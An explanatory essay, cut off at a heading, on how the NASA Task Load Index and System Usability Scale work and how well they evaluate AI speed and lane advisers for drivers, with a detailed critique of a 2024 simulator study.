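# Workload and usability questionnaires as tests of AI advice to drivers: the NASA Task Load Index and the System Usability Scale

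## Advice to drivers and the two questionnaires

The NASA Task Load Index (TLX) and the System Usability Scale (SUS) are short questionnaires that each yield a single score between 0 and 100. The TLX consists of six ratings of how demanding people found a task, and the SUS of ten statements about how usable they found a system. Sandra Hart of NASA and Lowell Staveland of San Jose State University developed the TLX in the 1980s, at first for aviation. John Brooke wrote the SUS in the same decade at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, for office software.

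Both forms have spread far beyond those beginnings. NASA describes the TLX on its website as the gold standard for measuring subjective workload. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that 522 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it between 2006 and 2024, including nearly one in ten CHI papers in 2024. Newer users of the forms include researchers who build AI systems that advise drivers. A volunteer drives with such a system for a few minutes and fills in one or both forms, and the researchers use the scores as evidence of how well the system suits people.

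### Advice and partial automation

In human-in-the-loop advice, an AI system recommends an action and a person decides whether and how to carry it out. Pilots get such advice from collision-avoidance systems that instruct them to climb or descend. Drivers get it in several forms.

Speed advice comes up most often below. In *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*, Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tried to smooth stop-and-go traffic by advising the driver of a single car what speed to keep. They trained their advisory systems with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. No driver could follow a speed that changed every moment, so each system must keep a recommendation for a fixed time, called the hold length, before it can issue a new one.

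Lane-change advice is coarser. Sun, Bang and Malikopoulos (2025), in *AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, built a system with only three outputs: move left, move right, or keep the lane. The human steers and accelerates, and may ignore the advice. In their model, the driver follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what he or she would have done anyway. The system estimates θ from how often the driver has complied so far and adjusts its recommendations accordingly. Sun and colleagues set the true θ to 0.5 and tested the system in a driving simulator with software in place of a human driver, so no one could fill in a questionnaire.

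Warnings tell drivers about a danger and let them decide how to respond. *Interaction-aware Lane-Changing Early Warning System in Congested Traffic* (2025) presents one such system and compares how sharply cars brake under different kinds of warning. Spoken assistants can also do this in conversation. The system in *Driver Assistant* (2025) uses a large language model to persuade distracted drivers to cut back on other activities, and drivers generally found it easier to understand than plain alerts. Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT on the Road*, had 40 people drive a simulator with no assistant, a scripted assistant and one that ran on ChatGPT.

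In the experiments reported in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), participants chose whether to accept a vehicle's suggestions about avoiding a collision, overtaking and picking a route. They followed the suggestions more often when the system was more accurate, but consistently at a rate below its stated accuracy. The opposite problem is overreliance, or following advice when it is wrong. Neither the TLX nor the SUS has an item about following advice too rarely or relying on it too much.

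Partial automation differs from advice in that the car helps to steer and control its speed. It is Level 2 in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually cited, which has six levels from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). *Levels of Automation*, a chart from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes the help at Level 2 as continuous and the driver as fully responsible for driving. The driver's job is to watch the road and step in when needed. SAE International defines the levels by the role a driver is supposed to play, so a driver who stops watching still counts as the driver.

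SAE International's levels exclude systems that inform, alert or warn a driver about hazards, because these systems neither do any of the driving nor change the driver's role. NHTSA puts warnings at Level 0, and Bond and colleagues place their talking assistant there too. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), however, describe advisory systems as Level 2 in *Lessons in Cooperation*, an interview study of the same kind of speed advice. That looks wrong by SAE International's test, because a recommended speed on a dashboard automates nothing. Their companion paper on congestion makes a better distinction, that drivers supervise semi-autonomous systems and intervene when something fails, but do the driving themselves with advisory systems.

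A low workload score can mean different things for a speed adviser and for partial automation, because the two give the driver different work. A driver with a speed adviser does everything an ordinary driver does and also has to read and weigh the advice, so a low score suggests that the advice adds little work. Under partial automation, the same score could come from a driver who is comfortably keeping watch or from one who has stopped watching.

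### Workload and the TLX

*Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) defines workload as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance on a task. Workload depends on both the person and the task, so a novice and an expert on the same road can have quite different workloads. It also depends on the standard the person is trying to meet. A driver who stops trying to match the recommended speed reduces their workload by accepting a worse result.

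People who rate "workload" on a single scale tend to mean different things by it, such as time pressure, effort, or how well they did. To address this, Hart and Staveland trimmed a nine-scale predecessor to six ratings and combined them according to what mattered to the rater in that task. NASA's 1986 manual for the computerized version sets out the procedure.

After the task, the person marks six lines, one for each subscale. Each line has 20 equal intervals and a word at each end. Researchers convert each mark to a number from 0 to 100, so each interval is worth five points. Five of the lines run from low to high. The performance line runs from good to poor, so that a higher number always raises the workload score.

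To get the weights, the person then looks at every possible pair of subscales, for example effort and mental demand, and picks the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. Six subscales make 15 pairs. The number of times the person picks a subscale is its weight, which can be anything from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The weighted score is:

Weighted TLX = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

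The table works through an invented driver who has just finished a drive with a speed adviser.

| Subscale | What the driver rates | Ends of the line | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, looking, remembering | low, high | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, turning, operating controls | low, high | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | low, high | 60 | 4 | 240 |
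| Performance | Success in reaching the goals, and satisfaction with it | good, poor | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard it was to reach that performance | low, high | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | Stress and irritation as against contentment | low, high | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | | 280 | 15 | 870 |

The weighted score is 870 ÷ 15 = 58.0. Mental demand accounts for 350 of the 870 points, about 40%, because this driver rated it highest and gave it the largest possible weight. Physical demand adds nothing to the score because the driver never picked it.

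Many researchers skip the pairs and use the raw TLX, the plain average of the six ratings:

Raw TLX = sum of the six ratings ÷ 6

For the same driver and the same drive, the unweighted average is 280 ÷ 6 = 46.7, more than 11 points below the weighted score. Averaging is the same as giving every subscale a weight of 2.5, so physical demand, which hardly matters to someone sitting in a car, counts as much as mental demand and pulls the score down. A workload score therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it. Researchers disagree about whether the weights make the TLX a better measure.

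The rules for collecting weights vary a little too. According to NASA's manual, weights can be collected at any point after the person has had some experience of the task, and one set will do for several versions of the same task. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes people making the 15 choices at the beginning of a study, according to their personal definition of workload. People are therefore answering slightly different questions under the two procedures, since a driver may think of workload in general as time pressure but find that the difficulty with a particular speed adviser was understanding its advice.

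The manual warns that the order of the performance scale has confused some people, who expect a high mark to mean that they did well. If the driver in the table wanted to report a fairly successful drive and marked 70 instead of 30, the weighted score would rise from 58.0 to 63.3 and the raw score from 46.7 to 53.3. In a small study, that could pass for a real difference between two advisers. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking the question so that a high mark means success, then reversing the answer afterwards. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, asked participants how successful they had been on a scale from 0 to 10, reversed that item, averaged all six items and multiplied by 10 to get a raw TLX between 0 and 100.

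Advice also makes ratings of success harder to interpret. Raters judge success against goals that they or the experimenter set, and a driver with an adviser can have two goals that conflict: driving safely and following the advice. A driver who ignores a dangerous recommendation meets the first goal but not the second, so two drivers who do exactly the same thing could mark opposite ends of the scale.

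### Usability and the SUS

Usability is harder to define than workload, and Brooke (1995), in *SUS: A Quick and Dirty Usability Scale*, denied that it exists in any absolute sense. A system is usable if it suits its purpose, for particular people doing particular tasks in a particular place. ISO 9241-11, the international standard that Brooke helped to write, divides usability into three parts: effectiveness (whether people can complete their tasks), efficiency (what resources they use in doing so) and satisfaction (how they feel about it). For a speed adviser, effectiveness might be whether the traffic flows more smoothly, and efficiency might be how often the driver has to look down at the dashboard. Brooke designed the SUS to measure people's opinion of a system, so it covers neither of these directly.

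The System Usability Scale is short because of the setting in which it was developed. In the mid-1980s Brooke ran a usability programme for the group in Reading, England, that made Digital's office software. Customers came to a laboratory and worked through exercises, usually for less than half an hour, and nobody wanted to fill in a long questionnaire afterwards. Brooke's team collected 50 candidate statements and had 20 colleagues, from secretaries to systems programmers, use them to rate two programs, one that everyone agreed was very easy to use and one that was almost impossible to use. The team kept ten statements that drew extreme answers and correlated strongly with one another. People tended to agree strongly with five of them and disagree strongly with the other five. The team alternated the two kinds, hoping to make people read each statement before ticking a box.

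*SUS: A Retrospective* describes Brooke's earlier work on displays for people who diagnose faults in industrial plants and on decision aids for doctors. In that work, users' opinions of the system mattered little, because safety depended on whether people reached the right conclusion with few mistakes. Opinions mattered for office software because a product with a bad reputation cost more to support and was harder to sell. Both concerns apply to a speed adviser, because drivers will switch it off if they dislike it and a mistake can cause a crash.

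The person fills in the form after using the system and before any discussion of it, giving a first reaction to each statement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable and even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the scoring rule turns the even ones round:

SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (answer − 1) over the odd items + sum of (5 − answer) over the even items]

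Each item contributes 0 to 4 points, so the ten items total at most 40. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score out of 100. The table shows a second invented driver's answers, with the statements shortened.

| Item | Statement, in brief | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Would need technical help to use it | 1 | 4 |
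| 5 | Functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | Cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | Felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | Had to learn a lot before starting | 2 | 3 |

The points add up to 32, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score of 80. In Brooke's scored example, they add up to 22, for a score of 55. Scores move only in steps of 2.5, and Brooke advises against interpreting single items on their own. Whether 80 is a good result depends on what other systems have scored.

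The System Usability Scale alternates favourable and unfavourable items. Anyone who ticks the same box throughout scores exactly 50, whichever box it is, because the points gained on the favourable items are lost on the unfavourable ones. A 50 can therefore come from a considered, lukewarm opinion or from a bored volunteer who wasn't paying attention.

Some of the statements fit a driving adviser poorly. A volunteer who has watched a recommended speed on a dashboard for a few minutes may have no view on whether the adviser's functions fit together, or whether running it would take a technician. Brooke says people who cannot answer should mark the middle, which scores 2 points out of 4. If the driver in the table had done so for items 4 and 10, the score would have dropped from 80 to 72.5 even though the driver's opinion had not changed.

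### The usual experiment

In most studies that use these forms to test advice to drivers, each person drives with several versions of the system, usually in a simulator, and fills in the forms from memory after each drive. NASA's manual also allows TLX ratings during a task, but a driver can hardly mark six lines while keeping up with traffic.

In *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), Hasan and colleagues recruited 16 people, mostly in their twenties, through flyers and emails at a university. Each person drove with nine speed advisers, covering three kinds of adviser with hold lengths of 5, 7 and 10 seconds. The researchers asked them to drive safely and follow the advice unless they judged it unsafe. Each trial lasted about five minutes. It began with 90 seconds without advice, so that stop-and-go waves could form, followed by 200 seconds with the adviser on. The driver then filled in the TLX,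 the SUS and one question about how likely they would be to use the system on real roads, and afterwards gave a short interview. This order follows Brooke's instruction that the SUS should come before any discussion.

Having everyone drive every version makes sense because, as Hart and Staveland found, people disagree widely about the number they give a task but agree quite well about which tasks are harder. If one group drove with adviser A and another with adviser B, a gap between the groups might only mean that one group rated everything higher. That habit cancels out when the same person rates both. A study in which everyone tries every version has a within-subjects design. Hasan and colleagues mistakenly call theirs "between-subjects", but every participant drove all nine versions.

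A weakness of the design is that each driver does several drives in a row. Hart notes that a rating can shift with what the person did just before, so an average adviser may feel restful after a bad one. Hasan and colleagues gave each driver a different random order, which keeps any one adviser from always benefiting but does not remove the effect from an individual rating. Each driver also gives 54 TLX ratings and 90 SUS answers across the nine versions, in a session of at most 90 minutes, so researchers may be tempted to leave out the 15 paired choices.

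Other studies use a smaller version of the same plan. Bond and colleagues had each driver try all three conditions. They measured lane-keeping and acceleration as well as the drivers' ratings, partly because earlier human-factors research had shown that people do not always perform best with the design they prefer.

### Validity, sensitivity and dissociation

The validity of a questionnaire score is how far it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. A SUS score of 80 may be good evidence that drivers liked an adviser but poor evidence that the adviser is safe. Hart and Staveland acknowledged that workload ratings are hard to validate because a task has no "actual" workload, separate from people's experience of it, against which to check them.

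Developers can still test a questionnaire in other ways, such as comparing it with a different measure of the same thing. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* page, part of a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, lists a test of validity in NASA's manual but no test of reliability (the consistency of a score). However, Hart and Staveland's chapter reports that ratings were fairly consistent when people repeated the tasks four weeks later. The catalogue's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* page (2025) lists neither test in Brooke's original chapter, but later researchers carried out both.

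Sensitivity is how reliably a score changes when the thing it is meant to measure changes. If one adviser is more tiring than another, a sensitive questionnaire will usually show it. Hart reviewed 550 studies that used or discussed the TLX and concluded that when a study finds no difference, it is almost impossible to tell whether the questionnaire missed a real change or there was none. This is a particular problem for studies of a dozen or so drivers, which can easily miss small differences.

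Dissociation occurs when two measures of supposedly the same thing, or measures of load and performance, move in different directions. A driver may follow difficult advice perfectly and finish exhausted. Hart gives the reverse example of long watch-keeping, where the task looks undemanding but people still report a very high workload. TLX scoring makes dissociation harder to see because a good performance rating lowers the total. Hart and Staveland chose that direction because they reasoned that lower workload usually goes with better performance. When a driver performs well through great effort, the performance rating offsets the effort rating and the overall score comes out in the middle.

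Hart and Staveland thought that ratings may come closest to the essence of mental workload, and researchers who share that view treat both questionnaires as quick and sensitive measures of what a system is like to use. Critics say the scores mix mood, expectation and success and do not measure workload or usability. Others would keep the ratings but write new questions for driving and automation. These researchers disagree about whether ratings match measurements of a driver's attention, whether good ratings accompany safe driving, how much a person can report after the trial, and whether scores from different studies can be compared.

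## A simulator study of speed advice

In 2023 no one had yet tested speed advice with fixed hold lengths on real drivers. *Towards Co-operative Congestion Mitigation* (2023) was a short plan for such a test, and Hasan and colleagues reported the finished study in two papers in 2024. One, on congestion, gives the driving results and the questionnaire scores for each adviser, and the other, on the interviews, gives the scores by hold length. The papers' averages agree to within rounding, so both describe the same 144 drives, in which 16 people each drove with nine advisers.

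The simulator's log, the two questionnaires and an interview support different conclusions about the advisers. Having all three kinds of evidence for each adviser makes the study a good test case.

### The nine advisers

Each adviser is built around a small neural network that takes the driver's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and outputs a recommended speed. A 5-second adviser issues 40 recommendations over 200 seconds of advice, a 7-second adviser about 29 and a 10-second adviser 20.

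Hasan and colleagues assumed in their training software that drivers take two to six seconds to react. If an adviser gave a new recommendation every five seconds, a real driver who took six seconds to react would still be responding to one when the next came.

The advisers also differ in their training. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that the software has learned for choosing an action, and the study compared three types:

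- The base policy follows an earlier design by Mayuri Sridhar and Cathy Wu. It earned reward only for the speed of the driver's own car, and it trained with simulated drivers who followed every recommendation exactly.
- The residual policy adds a correction of up to 10 metres per second, up or down, to the base policy's recommendation. Hasan and colleagues designed its reward to favour high speeds for every car on the road, short gaps between cars and small changes in the advice. Its simulated drivers reacted late and tended to drive faster or slower than advised.
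- The personalised policy is a residual policy that also receives an estimate of the driver's habits, which a second network infers from the person's recent driving.

All nine advisers could recommend speeds of up to 35 metres per second (78 mph), far above the steady 8.65 metres per second (19 mph) at which the researchers calculated that traffic on the road flows best. They had also trained advisers with a limit of 10 metres per second, but these did well only in software and broke down in a pilot study with human drivers. A drawback of the higher limit was that the base policy could jump by more than 50 mph between one recommendation and the next, whereas the residual policies kept their jumps below 20 mph.

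### The road and the drivers

Each driver shared a single-lane ring road, about 640 metres round, with 39 computer-controlled cars. Traffic researchers often use a ring because it simulates an endless highway. A red line on the speedometer marked the recommended speed, with a narrow green band around it. The driver's displayed speed turned green whenever it was inside the band.

The ten men and six women had held a licence for five or six years on average. They were unpaid volunteers, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers probably like driving simulators. Everyone first practised with an adviser that was not part of the test. During the nine trials, the drivers did not know which adviser they had.

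### Scores by hold length

| Hold length | Raw TLX (lower is better) | SUS (higher is better) | Likelihood of use, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10.39 | 46.97 | 1.85 |
| 7 seconds | 8.81 | 59.43 | 2.23 |
| 10 seconds | 6.49 | 69.89 | 2.81 |

Longer holds improved all three averages. Within each of the three policy types, the TLX score also fell and the SUS score rose every time the hold got longer.

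Neither paper states the scale of the TLX scores. It can't run from 0 to 10, because the average is 10.39. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, that average would mean that the drivers found the task almost effortless, which doesn't fit with their calling the same advice stressful. My best guess is that the researchers numbered the 20 intervals on each line and didn't multiply the scores by five.

On that reading, the three averages are about 52, 44 and 32 out of 100, and the gap between the shortest and longest holds is about 20 points.

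The interviews support the trend. One driver complained that the advisers with short holds asked them to "do too much in too little time". Another explained their frustration rating by saying that the advised speed kept changing as soon as they reached it. Drivers also disliked advice that stayed the same for a long time. It was easy to follow, but it made them wonder whether the system was reacting to the traffic, and some lost interest. So the ratings would probably not keep improving indefinitely with longer holds, although the study cannot show the hold length at which they would start to worsen. *Temporal Transfer Learning for Traffic Optimization with Coarse-Grained Advisory Autonomy* considers holds from 0.1 to 40 seconds, a much wider range than these drivers tried.

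Hasan and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of policy type and hold length, and kept the best. A 10-second adviser in the table therefore differs from a 5-second one in what it learned to recommend as well as in how long each recommendation lasts. This matters a lot for the base policy, because the 10-second version kept drivers more than 1 metre per second slower on average than the 5-second version. The two residual policies show the same trend in the ratings without any consistent change in speed, which makes it more likely that the hold length itself caused much of the trend.

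The likelihood-of-use question gave the most discouraging result of the three. It asked how likely drivers were to use the system on the highway, and even the 10-second advisers averaged below the midpoint of 3. A SUS score of about 70 evidently did not mean that drivers wanted the system in their car. Hasan and colleagues concluded that none of their advisers was ready for real roads.

### The congestion factor

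To measure how well each adviser smoothed the traffic, the researchers invented a score called the congestion factor:

Congestion factor = mean speed − log₁₀(standard deviation of speed)

Both speeds are in metres per second, and a higher score is better. The standard deviation measures how much the car's speed varied during the trial. With the residual policy at 5 seconds, drivers averaged 7.31 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2.03. The logarithm of 2.03 is 0.31, so the score comes to about 7.0. (The published figure is 7.03, because the researchers scored each drive before averaging.)

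The logarithm gives steadiness very little weight in the congestion factor. Across the nine advisers, mean speed ranged from 5.01 to 7.31 metres per second, which changes the score by 2.3 points. The standard deviation ranged from 1.55 to 2.34, which changes it by less than 0.2. In this study, the congestion factor therefore mostly measures average speed. The formula would also give an infinite score to a car that crawled along without ever changing speed.

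The formula uses only the speed of the driver's own car. This matters less on a single-lane ring, where nobody can overtake and one car cannot go much faster than the rest for long. A bigger limitation is that the formula does not measure safety. It includes neither the distance to the car in front nor hard braking, and the residual policies' reward encouraged shorter gaps. An adviser could raise the congestion factor by getting people to drive closer together.

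### Low workload and slow traffic

| Policy | Hold length | Raw TLX | SUS | Congestion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 s | 10.11 | 47.97 | 5.99 |
| Base | 7 s | 7.72 | 61.56 | 5.34 |
| Base | 10 s | 6.00 | 65.47 | 4.82 |
| Residual | 5 s | 10.72 | 47.97 | 7.03 |
| Residual | 7 s | 9.10 | 60.17 | 6.56 |
| Residual | 10 s | 6.43 | 72.50 | 6.62 |
| Personalised | 5 s | 10.33 | 45.00 | 6.23 |
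| Personalised | 7 s | 9.64 | 56.54 | 6.46 |
| Personalised | 10 s | 7.03 | 71.72 | 6.79 |

The base policy at 10 seconds had the lowest workload but also the worst congestion factor, while the residual policy at 5 seconds had the highest workload and the best congestion factor. Choosing an adviser by TLX score alone would have meant picking the one that did least for the traffic.

The interviews suggest that this was because the base policy often recommended the same slow speed for a whole trial, and holding a slow speed behind other cars takes little effort. With the 10-second version, drivers averaged 5 metres per second, or 11 mph. In Hart and Staveland's terms, these drivers had a lower workload but a worse result. One of them described the adviser as easy to follow, and another felt personally responsible for the traffic jam.

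With the personalised policy, longer holds both lowered the workload and improved the congestion factor, so the two extremes do not show that easy advice is generally bad for traffic. Over all nine advisers, the correlation between the TLX and the congestion factor is about 0.43, meaning that harder advice went with somewhat better traffic. Without the base policy at 10 seconds, the correlation drops to 0.08. That one adviser accounts for most of the apparent conflict between easy advice and good traffic, and on these figures the TLX is almost no use for predicting traffic flow.

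Hasan and colleagues report that the residual policies had a 17% to 40% advantage in the congestion factor. That range applies to the better of the two residual policies at each hold length. With a 5-second hold, the personalised policy beat the base policy by only 4%.

### What the drivers preferred

According to the congestion paper, drivers clearly preferred the residual policies in interviews. They described them as more reactive and more reasonable, and one thought the advice had guided them intelligently through the traffic. They called the base policy frustrating. The questionnaires did not show this preference. Average SUS scores were 58.3 for the base policy, 60.2 for the residual policy and 57.8 for the personalised one, and these differences are negligible given how widely individual scores varied.

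Hasan and colleagues noticed the mismatch and suggested that the SUS had missed the drivers' frustration because frustration is only one aspect of the questionnaire, but none of the ten SUS statements is about frustration. The TLX has a frustration subscale, and the obvious check is to compare the policies on it. Both papers give only the average of all six subscales, in which low mental demand and low effort with a slow, undemanding adviser can offset high frustration.

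The interviews have weaknesses too. The papers quote individual drivers but do not count how many preferred each policy, and the researchers who reported the preference had designed the residual policies. In the interview paper, a single researcher sorted the comments into themes.

Drivers might also have disliked good advice. Some wanted to drive at 25 to 30 mph and others at 30 to 35 mph, but traffic on the ring flows best at about 19 mph. Advice that suited the traffic was likely to feel slow to nearly everyone, whichever questionnaire they filled in.

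### Checking the statistics

The researchers tested their results with analysis of variance, which produces a number called F. F measures how large the differences between group averages are relative to the spread of individual scores around those averages. The p-value is the chance of getting an F at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

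One of the published p-values is wrong. Hasan and colleagues report that policy type had no significant effect on the TLX, with F(2,144) = 4.179 and p > 0.1, but that F gives a p-value of about 0.017, which is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The mean TLX scores were 7.94 for the base policy, 8.75 for the residual policy and 9.00 for the personalised policy, the opposite order to the interviews. The difference is small, about one point on what is probably a 20-point scale, and the test is one of several in the paper. The reported SUS result is consistent, with F = 0.504 and p > 0.5.

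The reported F values for hold length are 51.1 for the TLX and 40.5 for the SUS. A one-way analysis of the published averages and standard deviations, which treats all the ratings as if they came from different people, gives only about 15.6 and 14.9.

The gap probably comes from differences between drivers, which an analysis can subtract when each person has rated every adviser. Subtracting them leaves a smaller spread and a larger F. The reported F values for hold length and for policy type both imply the same leftover variance on the TLX, about 3.6, compared with 11.9 before any subtraction. This would be expected if the researchers had removed the differences between drivers from both tests.

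Subtracting them would be the right choice for a within-subjects design. The reported 144 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the spread) is a slip, because 144 is the total number of ratings. The effect of hold length does not depend on how the repeated ratings are analysed, since even the smaller F values correspond to p-values of around one in a million.

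### Repeated trials and ignored advice

When a driver crashed, the researchers repeated the trial, so the ratings describe completed runs. There were 14 crashes, an average of 0.875 per driver, and 144 completed drives, so roughly one attempt in eleven ended in a collision. The papers do not report crashes by adviser. If one adviser caused most of them, drivers got extra practice with it and then rated a run without a crash, which would make its scores too favorable.

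A close call could also change later ratings. One driver nearly crashed in an early trial and from then on ignored every recommendation above 20 mph. Others made their own rules, such as checking the gap ahead before speeding up, and applied them to later advisers that behaved quite differently. Hasan and colleagues found no significant effect of the order in which drivers used the advisers. That test would detect a general drift in the scores but could easily miss habits that differ between drivers.

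All 16 drivers said they disregarded recommendations they thought were too fast, as their instructions allowed, and half said they would ignore the advice in some form because they had lost trust in it. Asked about one trial, a driver replied, "It was great once I opted to ignore all the inputs." The papers give no figure for how closely people followed each adviser, so we can't tell whether a low workload rating means that the advice was easy to follow or that drivers had stopped following it.

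The study also had no drive without advice. Each trial began with 90 seconds of ordinary driving, but the drivers filled in the forms once, at the end. The scores can show that a 10-second hold was less demanding than a 5-second hold, but not whether either adviser made driving harder than having no adviser.

### Later studies

The congestion paper appeared in an ACM journal in October 2024, and Hasan and colleagues published a version of the interview paper in an IEEE magazine in 2025. The 2025 version again describes 16 drivers, so it seems to report the same experiment.

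*Modeling Driver Behavior in Speed Advisory Systems* (2025) uses data from a driving simulator to predict how a driver will respond to a recommended speed. The model updates during the drive, which helps most when the driver departs from the advice. Such a model could supply the record of compliance that the 2024 study lacks.

For *Driver's Response to Speed Advisory System and Implications on Traffic Performances*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Yang (2025) had 21 people drive 12 scenarios on a simulated two-lane highway. A speed advisory system told them to slow down ahead of a bottleneck. Yang recorded the time to collision, which is how long two cars would take to collide if both kept their current speed, and asked the drivers about trust, acceptance and how safe they had felt. The time to collision never fell below 6 seconds, which Yang took to mean that the advice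 had not raised the risk of a crash. But drivers felt less safe when the system told them to brake and the cars in the next lane were not slowing down.

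## The case for the questionnaires

Defenders of the two questionnaires can point to the speed-advice study, where both forms detected the effect of hold length with only 16 drivers, and the interviews explained it. They would expect this result, because researchers have been testing both forms since the 1980s and the scores usually change when a task or a design does.

### How Hart and Staveland built the TLX

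To find out what people mean by workload, Hart and Staveland first asked people in many occupations which of 19 factors were the same thing as workload, which were related to it and which were unrelated. For each of at least 14 factors, more than 60% of respondents said it was the same thing as workload, so Hart and Staveland then tried to identify the components of workload.

They settled on ten rating lines. One was for overall workload, and the other nine covered task difficulty, time pressure, the person's own performance, physical effort, mental effort, frustration, stress, fatigue and type of activity (whether the task relied on habit, rules or reasoning). Volunteers marked the lines after each task in 25 studies. The chapter analyses 16 of these studies, with 247 people and 3,461 sets of ratings, on tasks that ranged from mental arithmetic to flying a simulated aircraft.

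The researchers then judged each of the nine parts by whether it differed between kinds of task, whether it changed when experimenters made a task harder, how closely it followed the overall rating, how much it overlapped with the other scales and how much it mattered to the raters. Fatigue and type of activity had little to do with overall workload, so they dropped both. Stress followed the overall rating fairly well but overlapped with almost everything else, so they kept frustration instead, which seemed the less ambiguous word. They merged mental and physical effort into one scale, which they admit was arbitrary. They split task difficulty, the best predictor of the overall rating, into mental and physical demand.

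The five scales that remained after these cuts, before the split, predicted overall ratings almost as well as the original nine. In every group of experiments, they explained at most two percentage points less of the variance in those ratings.

The 16 experiments also changed the weighting. At first, people chose which factors mattered most to workload before they had done any task, and they ranked time pressure highest. Yet time pressure added little to predictions of their overall ratings, partly because few of the experiments varied it. Weighting by these advance opinions reduced disagreement between raters by about 20% on average but hardly made the score better at detecting a change in the task. Hart and Staveland therefore proposed collecting the 15 paired choices after people had done the task. Collecting them at the start of a study, as Hart later described, is something like the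 earlier procedure that the 1988 chapter had found inadequate.

### The validation study

To test the six new subscales, Hart and Staveland had six men perform 13 tasks, with at least eight blocks of trials on each. The tasks included tracking a moving target, memory tests, mental rotation and a simulation called POPCORN, in which a person supervises semi-automatic jobs that pile up if left alone. The men also rated their overall workload. The subscale ratings explained between 78% and 90% of the variance in the overall ratings, depending on the kind of task, and 86% across all tasks.

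Many ratings from only six men reveal little about how other people would rate the tasks. The standard of comparison was also another rating by the same men. The 86% is therefore good evidence that the six subscales cover what these men meant by workload, but no evidence that their sense of workload matched anything else.

In the same study, average POPCORN scores ranged from 200 on the hardest version to 700 on the easiest, and average workload ratings ranged from 47 to 73 across these versions. Once practice had brought performance to a steady level, the ratings stopped changing too. The weights also made sense. Mental demand was the main source of workload in logical reasoning, and physical demand was the main source in an unstable tracking task.

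A separate study, for which the chapter gives no sample size, tested whether people's ratings stay consistent over time. Participants rated easy and hard versions of three tasks aloud, on paper and on a computer, then repeated the procedure four weeks later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83, and the averages did not change significantly. The tasks ranked in almost the same order under all three methods, although computer ratings were 7 points higher than paper ones.

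The form is also quick to fill in. The six ratings took less than a minute, and the paired choices that set the weights took no more than two minutes for each type of task. If one set of weights is used for several versions of a task, as NASA's manual allows, weighting would have added about two minutes to a session with nine speed advisers, so lack of time is a weak reason for leaving it out.

### Why the feeling of workload matters

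Hart and Staveland also argued that felt workload is worth measuring because it changes what people do. Operators who think a task is too much for them may drop some of their jobs, rush their responses or settle for a worse result, even when the task is objectively easy.

Following a speed adviser is the easiest part of the driving task to drop, because nothing happens immediately if the driver stops looking at the recommended speed. On this view, an adviser that feels exhausting has a real fault, whatever measurements of the driver's attention might show.

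The chapter argues this point but doesn't test it. A test would have to keep a task the same, change only how hard people believed it was, and count the jobs they dropped. The speed-advice study can't settle the matter either, because the drivers who ignored recommendations mostly gave other reasons, such as distrust or advice that seemed too fast.

The claim that ratings are sensitive has better support. In three aircraft-simulator experiments, researchers measured pilots' workload both with ratings and with a second task that the pilots performed while flying. The two measures agreed, and the ratings were consistently more sensitive. All the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments and knew this sort of flying well, which probably helped them to judge its workload. A driver using a speed adviser for the first time has no such experience. Critics have since collected cases in which ratings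 and other measures disagree.

### Two decades of studies

By the time Hart surveyed 550 papers in 2006, researchers had translated the TLX into more than a dozen languages. About 31% of the papers dealt with visual or auditory displays and 26% with automation and decision aids, the category closest to AI advice. Another 8%, or roughly 44 papers, were about car drivers, and most of those were from the previous ten years.

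Hart concluded that the scale had been "reliably sensitive" to the changes that experimenters cared about. She knew the literature very well, but she had also helped to write the scale. The paper doesn't count how often the TLX responded to a change and how often it failed to, because Hart left the detailed list for a website. The 550 papers were also not a random sample, and studies that found no differences may be less likely to be published. The survey is still strong evidence that researchers in many fields found the scale useful.

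In 29 of the papers in the survey, researchers had compared the raw TLX with the weighted version. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. Hart concluded that "you can take your pick". This is reassuring for anyone who has used the raw average to compare two advisers, provided that both scores were calculated with the same formula.

Hart valued the six subscales at least as much as the total. In at least 40 papers, researchers analysed them instead of an overall score, and in nearly 20% they did both. The subscales can help a designer find the cause of a problem, which the total doesn't show. A speed adviser with a high temporal demand score may need longer holds, whereas one with a high frustration score and low demands may be giving advice that drivers think is wrong.

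### Testing the SUS

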